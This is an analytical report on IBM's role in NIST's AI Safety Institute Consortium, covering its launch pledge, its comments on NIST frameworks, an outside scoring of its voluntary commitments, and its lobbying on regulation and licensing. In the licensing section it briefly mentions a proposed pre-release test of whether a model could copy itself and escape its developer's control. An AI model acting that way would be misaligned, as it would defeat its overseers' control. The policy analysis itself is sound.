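# IBM in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium: what it promised, what it contributed and what followed

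## What IBM promised when it joined

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies that worked with the US government from February 2024 on guidance for testing artificial intelligence and managing its risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, hosted the group. IBM was one of more than 200 organisations in the first cohort. In 2026 NIST renamed the group and widened its scope.

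The public record of what IBM pledged is thin. IBM's chief executive gave a two-sentence statement at the launch, and the rest has to come from the terms that NIST set for every member.

### NIST, the executive order and the institute

NIST publishes guidance that organisations can choose whether to follow, and does not regulate. Its main work on AI before the consortium was the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, a guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST (2023) described the framework as a voluntary resource in its call for consortium members.

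The agency's workload grew sharply with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October. The Department of Commerce explained the same day how its agencies would divide the work. NIST would lead on the technical side, with standards for developing the most advanced models safely and environments for testing them. The compulsory part went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would use the Defense Production Act to make developers report how they tested their models and protected them from theft. So IBM took on no regulatory duty by joining NIST's consortium, and a company that stayed out escaped none. (Some of the press coverage blurred this. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, wrote that NIST handled AI safety and regulation for the government, which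 is misleading about the second.)

The order's instructions to NIST matter here because the consortium existed largely to help carry them out. A chart by the law firm Brownstein lists what NIST had to produce within 270 days, which ran to 26 July 2024:

- a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content
- a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's existing guide to writing software securely
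- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. These were aimed especially at "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious risks to security or public safety if someone misuses them.

NIST also had to write guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-generated content, so that people could tell the two apart.

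On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would create a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to lead this work. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) gave the institute and the consortium the joint purpose of building the government's ability to evaluate advanced models directly, researching evaluation methods, and publishing guidance.

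It was much less clear who would pay for the institute. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that senators from both parties had requested $10 million to set it up, but that it was not yet known whether they would get the money. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led AI efforts at the consultancy Accenture, told VentureBeat that the institute was an unfunded mandate. NIST had already written that it would rely heavily on industry and other outsiders to carry out the order, so what members contributed had some practical importance.

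### How an organisation joined

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice published on 2 November in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, set out the terms for joining. Each applicant had to submit a letter of interest stating its intended role, its expertise, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use in the consortium's work. If NIST accepted the letter, the applicant signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner.

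NIST expected members to contribute:

- technical expertise in at least one of seventeen areas, which ranged from red-teaming and AI governance to psychometrics and economic analysis
- models, data or products that would help show how to make AI systems safe and trustworthy using the AI RMF
- infrastructure support for consortium projects
- space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

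NIST is unlikely to have expected every member to contribute everything on the list, including hosting conferences, although that is what the list means if read literally. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said at the time that organisations could contribute through "combinations of expertise, products, data and models". A member that supplied only useful expertise in one area would arguably have met the expectation.

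In the notice, NIST set no minimum for staff, hours, data or computing, and no deadline for any member's contribution. It did not ask members to publish an account of what they had done or to adopt the guidance they helped write. It also warned applicants that it could not guarantee to use the products they proposed.

The contract does not seem to have filled these gaps for individual companies. In the slides for NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, held for prospective members in November 2023, agency staff said of the agreement for a NIST-led consortium that "everyone signs the same one". If that held here, IBM's agreement did not list deliverables specific to IBM. Membership carried a fee, which VentureBeat reported as $1,000 a year.

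NIST promised in its notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", so a reader could fairly expect some public record of who did what.

### The five working groups

Members worked in groups. At the November workshop, NIST proposed four, on generative AI, synthetic content, the evaluation of AI capabilities, and society and technology. By the time the consortium was running, there were five. The society and technology group was gone, and there were new groups for safety and security and for red-teaming, which had at first been a topic within the evaluation group.

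In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) presented the five groups as the means to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order. They match the order's assignments closely enough that the purpose of each is fairly easy to work out from those assignments, the Federal Register notice and the workshop proposals:

| Working group | What it was for |
| --- | --- |
| Risk Management for Generative AI | Applying the AI RMF to generative AI: which risks it brings and how to manage them |
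| Synthetic Content | Ways to authenticate, detect and label AI-generated material, including watermarks and deepfakes |
| Capability Evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for measuring what a model can do, above all what could cause harm |
| Red-Teaming | Methods and skills for deliberately provoking failures, with dual-use foundation models a priority |
| Safety and Security | Secure development of generative AI, and managing the safety and security of the most capable models |

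The boundaries were probably looser than a table suggests. On 26 July 2024, the day the 270 days ran out, NIST released draft guidance on managing the risk that people would misuse dual-use models, for example to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks. It presented the draft as part of its work on evaluation and red-teaming, though the subject also falls under safety and security.

### The launch and the "founding members"

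Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet assembled. At the press conference, Raimondo said the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry", according to FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders*.

NIST's published membership list includes IBM. NIST marked five organisations as provisional members, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, but IBM was not one of them.

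IBM was a founding member of the consortium, but that was less of a distinction than the phrase suggests. NIST's term was "inaugural cohort", and the cohort had more than 200 members, including most of the large American AI developers, the New York Public Library and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports over 600 letters of interest, so roughly one applicant in three was in at the start. NIST had said in its notice that it would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis, so an early place may reflect prompt paperwork as much as anything else. The first cohort would also have made up most of the later membership, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) puts at just over 290 in December 2024.

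IBM's attendance at a roundtable is one sign that it was somewhat more central to the consortium than its place on the list implies. Raimondo held the roundtable with AI developers and users in conjunction with the launch. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium* names nine organisations that sent representatives, including IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Pfizer. The discussion covered the need for evaluations of AI models, education about good practice, and international compatibility. The department reported that participants were eager to take part in its work, but it did not attribute a specific offer to any of them.

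### What IBM's chief executive offered

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive, gave the company's statement for the launch. PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety* has the fullest version. Krishna predicted that the new institute would play a critical role in making American AI responsible and trustworthy, then pledged IBM's support: "IBM is proud to support the institute through our AI technology and expertise". He ended by commending Raimondo and the administration.

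Krishna's words correspond to the first two items on NIST's list, which were expertise and then models, data or products. He did not mention infrastructure or premises. He also did not name a model, tool, team or working group, or say how much IBM would give, by when, or how anyone could check that it had. He had welcomed the executive order the previous October, in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, but that statement was about the order and came before NIST called for members.

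No fuller IBM statement about joining has surfaced in the launch coverage or on a NIST page of members' perspectives, though one may exist in IBM's own archives. On the available evidence, IBM promised support in general terms, without naming a deliverable, date or measure. Almost any real participation would fulfil that promise.

This was fairly normal for the occasion. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the press that the company was enthusiastic about being part of the consortium. John Brennan of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI models, praised the administration for recognising the value of evaluation and red-teaming. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, described what Amazon would be doing, but the passage that FedScoop quotes nearly matches the wording of NIST's own notice.

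The chipmaker Nvidia was more specific. In NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, the company wrote that it would take part in working groups and that it planned to draw on:

- a range of computing resources
- best practices for putting AI risk-management frameworks into effect and for making AI models transparent
- several of its own open-source tools for AI safety, red-teaming and security.

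Nvidia did not say how much computing it would provide, which tools, or when. It mentioned NeMo Guardrails, its software for keeping language models' answers accurate and on topic, as an example of work it was already doing. The $30 million contribution in the same announcement was for a separate programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot. Nvidia's promise was therefore still a statement of intent, and its difference from IBM's should not be overstated. But an outsider can ask whether the consortium used Nvidia's computing resources, or whether the red-teaming group tried its tools. Krishna's sentence contains nothing as specific to check.

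Another member, LF AI & Data, is the arm of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI. White, Malaika and colleagues announced on its behalf that people from its generative AI community had joined all five working groups. Krishna did not say in his statement whether IBM meant to join all of the groups or only one.

IBM most likely described its promises in its letter of interest, where NIST required every applicant to set out its role, expertise and products. The letter does not appear to be public. NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters and warned that it would not treat anything in them as proprietary, so commercial secrecy would be a weak reason to refuse a request for IBM's.

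## What IBM can be shown to have contributed

Krishna named no deliverable, so testing his pledge means looking at what IBM did and deciding whether it counts. The clearest evidence is four sets of written comments that IBM sent to NIST in its own name between 2021 and 2024. IBM also worked through the AI Alliance, a coalition it co-founded with Meta, but its share of that work is hard to separate from that of other members. The consortium's joint output is even harder to credit to IBM, because NIST described the work without naming the companies that did it.

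IBM gave NIST some expertise in its four sets of comments, but even these are not evidence of work done through the consortium. NIST invited comments from anyone, and IBM sent two of the four before there was a consortium to join and a third a week before the launch.

### Comments on the AI Risk Management Framework

IBM took part in the AI RMF from its early stages, when NIST had little more than a list of questions. IBM (2021) answered them in a letter from the two co-chairs of its AI Ethics Board. The company proposed definitions of explainability, transparency, fairness and robustness, and pointed NIST to its own tools, chiefly AI FactSheets, which record facts about a model such as its purpose, its data and the steps its developers took. Krishna promised roughly this kind of "technology and expertise" more than two years later.

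IBM's comments of April 2022 are more useful for tracing influence, because the company was responding to a draft and its requests can be set beside the final text. IBM (2022) praised the draft and agreed with most of it. Its main requests, and what NIST did in the final framework of January 2023, were:

| What IBM asked for | What NIST did |
| --- | --- |
| Put "magnitude" or "degree of" before "adverse impacts" in the definition of risk | Defined risk by an event's probability and the "magnitude or degree" of its consequences |
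| Use the terms "provider" and "owner" to separate those who develop AI systems from those who deploy them | Described the people involved by their tasks, with AI development as a category of its own |
| Treat broad societal risks as outside the framework's scope | Listed threats to civil liberties and rights among the harms that risk management can reduce |
| Simplify the "map, measure, manage" structure, preferably into design, development and deployment | Kept map, measure and manage as core functions |

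NIST's definition of risk is the best candidate in the record for IBM's influence. In the March 2022 draft, NIST made risk depend on "the adverse impacts that could arise if the circumstance or event occurs" and on how likely they were. Read literally, this leaves out severity, since a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours and one that gives a patient the wrong dose both have an adverse impact. IBM objected that risk also depends on how badly the event affects someone, and suggested adding words to say so.

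NIST published a second draft in August. In its notes for reviewers of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the agency wrote that it had incorporated the constructive feedback it received, but did not say whose it was. The final wording, in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), includes both words that IBM had offered as alternatives: "the magnitude or degree of the consequences of the corresponding event".

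That is a close match, and IBM's comment plausibly played a part, but there are other explanations. *Class*, an online transcription of the definition, includes NIST's note that it adapted the text from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, and from a 2016 circular by the White House budget office. NIST also widened the definition to cover good consequences as well as bad ones, which IBM had not asked for, so it was probably doing more than fixing the sentence IBM criticized. Other commenters could also easily have spotted the same gap, because severity is a basic part of risk.

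The result on roles is more mixed. NIST's *Appendix A* sets apart the people who build, train and test models, which partly matches what IBM wanted, but it does not organise the list around IBM's two terms. The list is closer to IBM's advice of 2021, when the company warned NIST against "artificial categories" such as "users" and recommended describing real functions instead.

IBM had a commercial reason to want responsibility divided by role. It told NIST in 2021 that many of its AI products were general-purpose tools, which clients used to build systems with their own data. A framework that divided responsibility this way would tend to put more of it on those clients, which helps explain why IBM kept returning to the request. The request can still be reasonable, since a toolmaker often cannot know what a client will do with the tool.

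NIST was inviting organisations to write "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular setting. IBM also wrote in the 2022 letter that it looked forward to contributing one, an offer that is easier to check than Krishna's.

### The two filings of 2024

IBM's next filing, on 1 February 2024, responded to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). NIST had asked the public for information to help it carry out the executive order, including its work on evaluation and red-teaming. These were also subjects for the consortium, but the range of respondents suggests that IBM's filing was not an early contribution to it. NIST lists 242 responses, including ones from Greenpeace USA, National Nurses United, a group of state governments and thirteen anonymous senders.

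NIST wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the responses had informed three of its drafts: the generative AI companion to the AI RMF, a report on synthetic content and a plan for engagement on international AI standards. NIST credited the responses as a whole, which shows that it heard from IBM but not whether any of IBM's points reached a draft. NIST put the responses on a public docket, NIST-2023-0009, so a reader can compare IBM's text with the three drafts.

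The fourth filing is the only one that IBM made as a member. It concerned SP 800-218A, the guide to developing generative AI securely that the executive order had required. NIST published a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. According to NIST (2024), IBM's arrived on 31 May, one of 25. (Some accounts would put it in June, which is when the trade press reported it.)

*IBM to NIST* (Livesay, 2024) quoted IBM's central request, which was for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers" across the practices in the guide. For example, the guide advises restricting access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. If one company trains the model, a second builds it into a product and a bank buys the product, IBM wanted NIST to spell out which of them should do what, for this practice and the others.

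NIST had already named these three kinds of organisation before IBM commented. In their April 2024 draft of *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues addressed producers of AI models, producers of systems that use those models, and acquirers of those systems. IBM wanted NIST to apply these categories practice by practice.

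IBM had asked NIST to set out which organisation should do what, and for the most part NIST did not. In the final version of July 2024, Booth and colleagues wrote that several organisations might share responsibility for the practices, and that a buyer could agree with its suppliers on who does what. They may have added this in response to comments, but it leaves the division of labour to contracts. The Printer Working Group's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a set of slides for an industry standards group, reproduces much of NIST's table of practices. Each task comes with a priority and with recommendations, considerations or notes, but there is no column for the organisation that should carry it out.

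The guide's scope may explain some of this. Booth and colleagues left out the deployment and operation of AI systems, in line with the existing framework for secure software, so they had limited room to list deployers' duties.

Even if NIST had accepted the request in full, that would be weak evidence that IBM supported the AI Safety Institute. NIST's authors came from its Information Technology Laboratory, and their co-authors were one person from the government's cybersecurity agency and one from a private firm. They wrote that they had gathered industry expertise mainly at a workshop in January 2024, about three weeks before the consortium's launch. They also thanked "external experts", who may have included consortium members, but did not name IBM or any other commenter.

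The software trade association BSA (2024) also made a request similar to IBM's. On the day that NIST received IBM's comments, BSA asked the agency to fit the practices in its generative AI profile to each organisation's role. The overlap is not surprising, since IBM had recommended BSA's risk framework to NIST in 2021 and 2022. However, if NIST had changed a text in this direction, an outsider would have struggled to tell whose comment prompted the change.

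### The AI Alliance's comment on misuse

The AI Alliance is a coalition that supports open-source AI. IBM and Meta founded it in December 2023 with about 50 members and collaborators, and by February 2025 it had more than 140. In September 2024 the Alliance commented on NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse that NIST released in July. NIST published a second draft in January 2025.

The AI Alliance wrote that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", which is the strongest claim of influence that anyone connected with IBM has made. Its comment on AI 800-1 is more directly related to Krishna's pledge than IBM's own filings are, because AI 800-1 came from the institute he had promised to support.

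But the Alliance did not list the recommendations it believed NIST had adopted, and "many" could mean a few substantial changes or a lot of small ones. Testing the claim would mean matching each recommendation to the first draft and looking for a corresponding change in the second, as above for the definition of risk. Until someone does this and publishes the result, the claim remains the Alliance's assessment of its own success. It could well be right, since organisations that comment on drafts sometimes get what they ask for, and NIST issued the second draft partly to revise the first.

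Even if a match were confirmed, the Alliance has so many members that crediting IBM would also require evidence that its staff wrote the relevant recommendation or argued for it within the Alliance. IBM probably had some say as a co-founder, but co-founding shows no more than that. Non-members of the consortium could also have submitted such a comment, as they could filings like IBM's.

### What the consortium produced together

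The clearest account of joint work comes from the consortium's first in-person plenary, at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST reported that members presented work on three subjects:

- a voluntary reporting template, with which organisations could share how they manage the risks of generative AI under NIST's guidance
- ways to evaluate whether foundation models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering what a model can do, how an attacker might use it and how to design the tests
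- safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

This output is real and fits the working groups' assignments fairly well. The template might have suited IBM, which had been sending NIST ideas about documenting AI systems since its FactSheets proposal of 2021, but that is only a guess about where IBM would have been useful. NIST did not identify who presented, who wrote the template or which companies worked on the biology.

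No IBM employee's name has surfaced in working-group papers, task groups or talks from this period. This is weak evidence that IBM did not contribute, because NIST's account of the plenary names no contributing company and would read the same whether IBM had led a working group or never attended a meeting. A published list of contributors that omitted IBM would be stronger evidence.

IBM's membership does not show that it contributed to any particular piece of the consortium's work, such as the reporting template, because the consortium had more than 290 members. IBM may still have contributed without leaving a public record, since companies often send staff to technical groups without announcing it and the pledge did not oblige IBM to publish an account. Minutes, attendance lists or drafts with named contributors would settle the question, and NIST is better placed than IBM to release them.

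### IBM's own account, one year on

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) mentioned neither NIST nor the consortium, although it was a good opportunity for the company to describe its part. IBM published it on 7 February 2025, a day before the anniversary of the consortium's launch. It explained how IBM governed AI and how this matched the commitments on frontier AI safety that the company had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. It also described several partnerships, including the AI Alliance, the Partnership on AI, joint laboratories with MIT and Notre Dame, and a project on data standards with the Data & Trust Alliance and 18 other enterprises.

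The omission is weak evidence that IBM did not regard the consortium as one of its main safety efforts, since a list that long would probably have included it if so. But IBM added that these were only some of its partnerships, and it referred in general terms to working with governments on standards. The timing may also have mattered, because President Trump had revoked the executive order behind much of the consortium's work only weeks earlier.

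IBM also mentioned technology that would have suited the consortium, such as a family of models that detect risks in prompts and responses. It had released these under an open licence, so NIST and other members could use them without asking. It would be a contribution of a kind if the red-teaming group used them, but IBM did not claim that the group had.

### How an outside study scored IBM

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked IBM's conduct against a related set of promises. It examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. IBM made these commitments in September 2023, five months before it joined the consortium. The study broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024.

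IBM met 16 of the 30, or 53.3 percent, which was also the average score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. IBM had the highest score of any company outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

IBM received only one of its points for belonging to the consortium. Companies had promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards and good practice, and Wang and colleagues accepted membership as enough. All 16 companies received that point, so it doesn't measure how active IBM was.

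The researchers did not credit consortium members with taking part in a forum that shares information on risks, because it was unclear whether the consortium did this. They also found no evidence that companies were using the consortium to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing such information, through separate agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models.

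IBM received four of its 16 points automatically, because they were for watermarking and tracing audio and images, which its flagship models did not generate. It received another, for sharing information with other companies, because it belonged to the AI Alliance. Besides these five and the consortium point, IBM received ten for things it had done or published. Six of the ten were for public reporting, mostly about its Granite models.

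IBM scored zero on the three red-teaming indicators, although red-teaming was one of the consortium's five subjects. It had used staff volunteers and an outside company to test Granite, and it got a separate point for publishing results. Wang and colleagues withheld the red-teaming points because IBM had not shown that the testing covered the required risks or explained how the outside company worked. They scored only what companies disclosed about themselves, so a company could score zero for work it had done but not disclosed. They also had to interpret vague promises. The two initial scorers agreed on about three-quarters of their decisions, and the team then settled the rest.

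## How membership fitted what IBM asked of lawmakers

Joining the consortium was consistent with most of what IBM had told lawmakers since 2020. The company wanted bodies like NIST to bring industry together and write shared standards, which was roughly the consortium's purpose. Membership fitted less well with IBM's view that rules should depend on how people use AI, because the AI Safety Institute concentrated on testing what the most capable models can do.

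In 2023 IBM told the Senate that the law should require companies to assess high-risk uses of AI, but by 2025 it wanted those assessments to be voluntary.

### Precision regulation

IBM calls its approach "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, stricter where the risk is higher, instead of rules for the technology itself. Two of its policy staff set this out in January 2020 in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. Fortune (2020) described the aim as rules stricter than industry might produce alone but milder than governments might impose. IBM proposed that companies should:

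- appoint a lead official for AI ethics
- assess each system's potential for harm, in more depth for higher-risk uses
- disclose what a system is for
- be able to explain any result with significant implications for a person
- test for bias, robustness and security, both before and after release.

For high-risk uses, a company would document its assessment in detail, keep it for a minimum period and make it auditable.

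IBM divided these duties between "providers" and "owners", terms it later urged NIST to use. Here, owners included companies that train models as well as those that operate them. The two groups would share responsibility for testing, but owners would do most of the monitoring after release. This division is awkward for today's general-purpose models, because one company often trains a model that many others operate. IBM later used the terms "developers" and "deployers", which are easier to apply.

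Christina Montgomery of IBM presented this approach to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for the two products differ because of how the products are used, not because of the wrench. She classed systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment as high-risk, and chatbots that draft emails or recommend restaurants as low-risk.

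### Whether the law should require testing

In 2020, IBM wanted policies that encouraged companies to test AI systems, but thought agreed standards could achieve this without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". As an incentive, it suggested some protection from liability for companies that certified that they met recognised standards.

Montgomery went further in 2023, telling the senators that for higher-risk uses, companies "should be required to conduct impact assessments" showing how their systems perform on tests for bias, and to attest that they had done so. She also wanted deployers to keep monitoring and retesting high-risk systems, and developers to disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. She was asking for binding law, although companies would still have assessed their own systems.

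In her written answers the next month, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) added some limits: existing regulators would enforce the rules, individuals would get no new right to sue over breaches, and federal law would override state laws on similar matters.

IBM was no longer asking for compulsory assessments when it advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan on 28 February 2025. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) listed "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" among possible controls for high-risk uses. It also listed bias testing, but did not make clear whether that would be voluntary too. IBM still supported requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI and what data a developer used to train a model.

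IBM gave no reason for the change. The new administration's dislike of regulation probably contributed, since IBM praised a "permissive regulatory regime" in the same filing. IBM was also worried about the number of state AI bills and asked for a federal law to override them. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found that overriding state laws was a common theme in technology companies' filings.

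### One model, two firms

Suppose that two firms use the same model from Granite, IBM's family of language models. One uses it to summarise meetings and the other to screen job applicants. IBM did not work through this case, but its proposals of 2020 and 2023 imply roughly the following:

| Duty | Summarising meetings | Screening applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the risk | A brief appraisal by IBM and the firm | A detailed, documented assessment that others can audit |
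| Show the results of bias tests | Probably none | The hiring firm assesses the system and attests to it, with IBM sharing responsibility for testing |
| Disclose the use of AI | Perhaps unnecessary | The hiring firm tells applicants |
| Explain results | Probably unnecessary | The hiring firm explains how the system reached its recommendation |
| Monitor after launch | Little or none | The hiring firm monitors and retests |
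| Disclose technical information about the model | IBM | IBM |

The tier depends on how a model is used, so it can change even if the model doesn't. If the first firm began rating employees on what they said in meetings, it would take on most of the duties in the right-hand column, and someone at the firm would have to notice the change.

Executive Order 14110, by contrast, required developers to report to the government if they trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how customers would use it. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set other criteria.

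A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, released in October 2024, has about 8 billion parameters, and IBM trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

This is about 1/170 of the threshold, so IBM would have had nothing to report about the model under this rule, even if every large employer in the country used it to reject job applicants. The rule would have covered any model above the threshold, including one used only to summarise meetings.

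The two approaches targeted different problems. The threshold was a rough proxy for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing discrimination in hiring. But tiers by use also leave a gap, since they give a government little reason to look at a very capable model before someone uses it for something high-risk.

### Where membership fitted and where it strained

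IBM's tiers need agreed tests, because if the hiring firm has to show that its screening system is fair and reliable, each firm will otherwise choose the test that suits it. In 2020 IBM had asked governments to use bodies such as NIST to convene interested parties and develop "definitions, benchmarks, frameworks and standards". It also wanted public money for testbeds where people from different fields could work on measuring accuracy, fairness and security. The consortium that NIST hosted four years later was close to what IBM had requested.

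However, the consortium's priorities differed somewhat from IBM's. NIST prioritized red-teaming of dual-use foundation models, and members presented work on chemical and biological misuse at the December 2024 plenary. None of the five working groups focused specifically on uses such as hiring or lending, which might have fitted best in the abandoned group on society and technology.

This strain is easy to exaggerate, because IBM objected to regulating models regardless of use, which is different from objecting to measuring what they can do. Krishna also took the institute's main worries seriously. In an interview with Armitage (2023) before that year's AI safety summit in Britain, he called the misuse of AI for bioterrorism and cyberattacks "a good topic to worry about". He had also welcomed the executive order, which included the reporting rule, while repeating that IBM wanted a risk-based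 approach.

### The letters of 2024

IBM twice joined other organisations in asking Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, which would have made it harder for a later administration to close or redirect it. More than 45 organisations signed the first letter, dated 29 July 2024, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* presented the letter as support for the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which the committee was to consider two days later.

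The signatories argued that voluntary standards would speed up the adoption of AI. Many businesses were holding back because they were unsure of the risks, and those outside the technology industry often could not develop their own tests. NIST could supply guidelines and tests, and would do this mainly through the consortium. Other companies would be more likely to find the guidelines practical because companies helped to write them.

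This is plausible, but the evidence in the letter was thin. The signatories cited a December 2023 survey in which 52 percent of small businesses saw data privacy, and 50 percent saw uncertainty over regulation, as a barrier to adopting AI. The survey supports the claim that businesses were worried, but not that voluntary standards would reassure them. Clear binding rules might equally reassure a business that is unsure what the law will require. The signatories also quoted praise for the institute from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had itself signed the letter.

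The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that week. According to its *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the institute would have developed measurement science, voluntary guidelines and "rigorous testing for advanced AI models and systems". The bill also provided for testbeds with the national laboratories, which resembled IBM's 2020 request.

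On 21 October IBM signed a second letter, this time to the leaders of both chambers, which had more than 60 signatories according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. The House Science Committee had by then advanced its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), and the signatories wanted the two chambers to agree on a final text before the end of the year. They asked for an institute focused on research and on testing AI systems before deployment. IBM was therefore supporting voluntary testing of models whose eventual uses might not yet be known.

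Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both lapsed.

### Licensing and open models

Licensing would have gone much further, because developers would have needed the government's permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for it at the same hearing as Montgomery. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he wanted a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence of a company that broke safety standards. A model would have to pass tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

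Altman said licensing was for much more powerful future models, not for what models could do in 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before any widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews.

Montgomery opposed a new agency and argued that existing regulators could act sooner. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the powers they needed, and she agreed, which weakened her case for relying on them. She was less definite about licensing. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". She was under some pressure and Graham cut her off, so the answer may not have been a considered position.

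IBM has been firmer in print, calling licensing "a serious blow to open innovation" in an article that IT-Online carried. It argued that licences raise costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones and open-source developers, and that established companies may then shape the rules to suit themselves. An IBM official was still arguing against a licensing regime in the Daily Tribune (2025).

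The same concern explains much of IBM's defence of open models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 IBM told the administration that outside scrutiny helps people find and fix flaws, and that export controls should cover hardware but not weights. It argued that no robust evidence showed that open weights increased the risks. One of its sources was a 2024 RAND report, which IBM summarised as finding that leading models gave would-be biological attackers nothing they could not get from simple web searches.

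That evidence concerned the models of the time, and IBM's own account of the risks had changed by April 2026. Anthropic had just restricted access to its model Claude Mythos, which it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert. *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026), IBM's reply, accepted that "the risks are real" but argued that critical technologies tend to be safer when more people can inspect them.

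Open-source software provides some support for this, since outsiders do find bugs that its developers missed. The comparison is weaker for model weights, because nobody can yet read them and correct a fault the way a programmer can with source code. A developer also cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Licensing came up again a few weeks later, when, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Trump administration briefly considered it for the most powerful models. It settled on a much lighter order, which the president signed on 2 June 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies could choose to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and that the order ruled out treating this as a licensing requirement. Krishna (2026) applauded the order the day it was signed, in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive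 Order*. So IBM could support a scheme based on what models can do, as long as taking part was voluntary.

### Objections and replies

Voluntary guidance can become a substitute for binding rules, because companies can point to it when lawmakers propose something stricter. IBM had a good answer to this concern in 2023, since it was also asking Congress for binding rules on high-risk uses. That answer is weaker for 2025, because the hiring firm in the example might have had fewer binding duties than before if Congress had overridden state AI laws and left impact assessments voluntary.

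IBM could answer that discrimination law would still apply. It wrote that employers who use AI "cannot claim immunity from employment discrimination charges" in *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, another printing of its case against licensing, published by Inquirer Business. But discrimination cases usually come after someone has lost a job opportunity, and an assessment is meant to find the problem before then.

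Tiers by use also put much of the work on customers. The hiring firm has to assess, explain and monitor a model that it did not train and may not understand well. IBM replies that developers would have duties too, including disclosure, and should be liable for harm they cause. Krishna made this case in Washington in 2023, but *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* reports that he acknowledged IBM's own legal risk would be limited, partly because it mainly builds models for other companies. Like IBM's similar requests to NIST, this division of duties suited the company but could still be reasonable.

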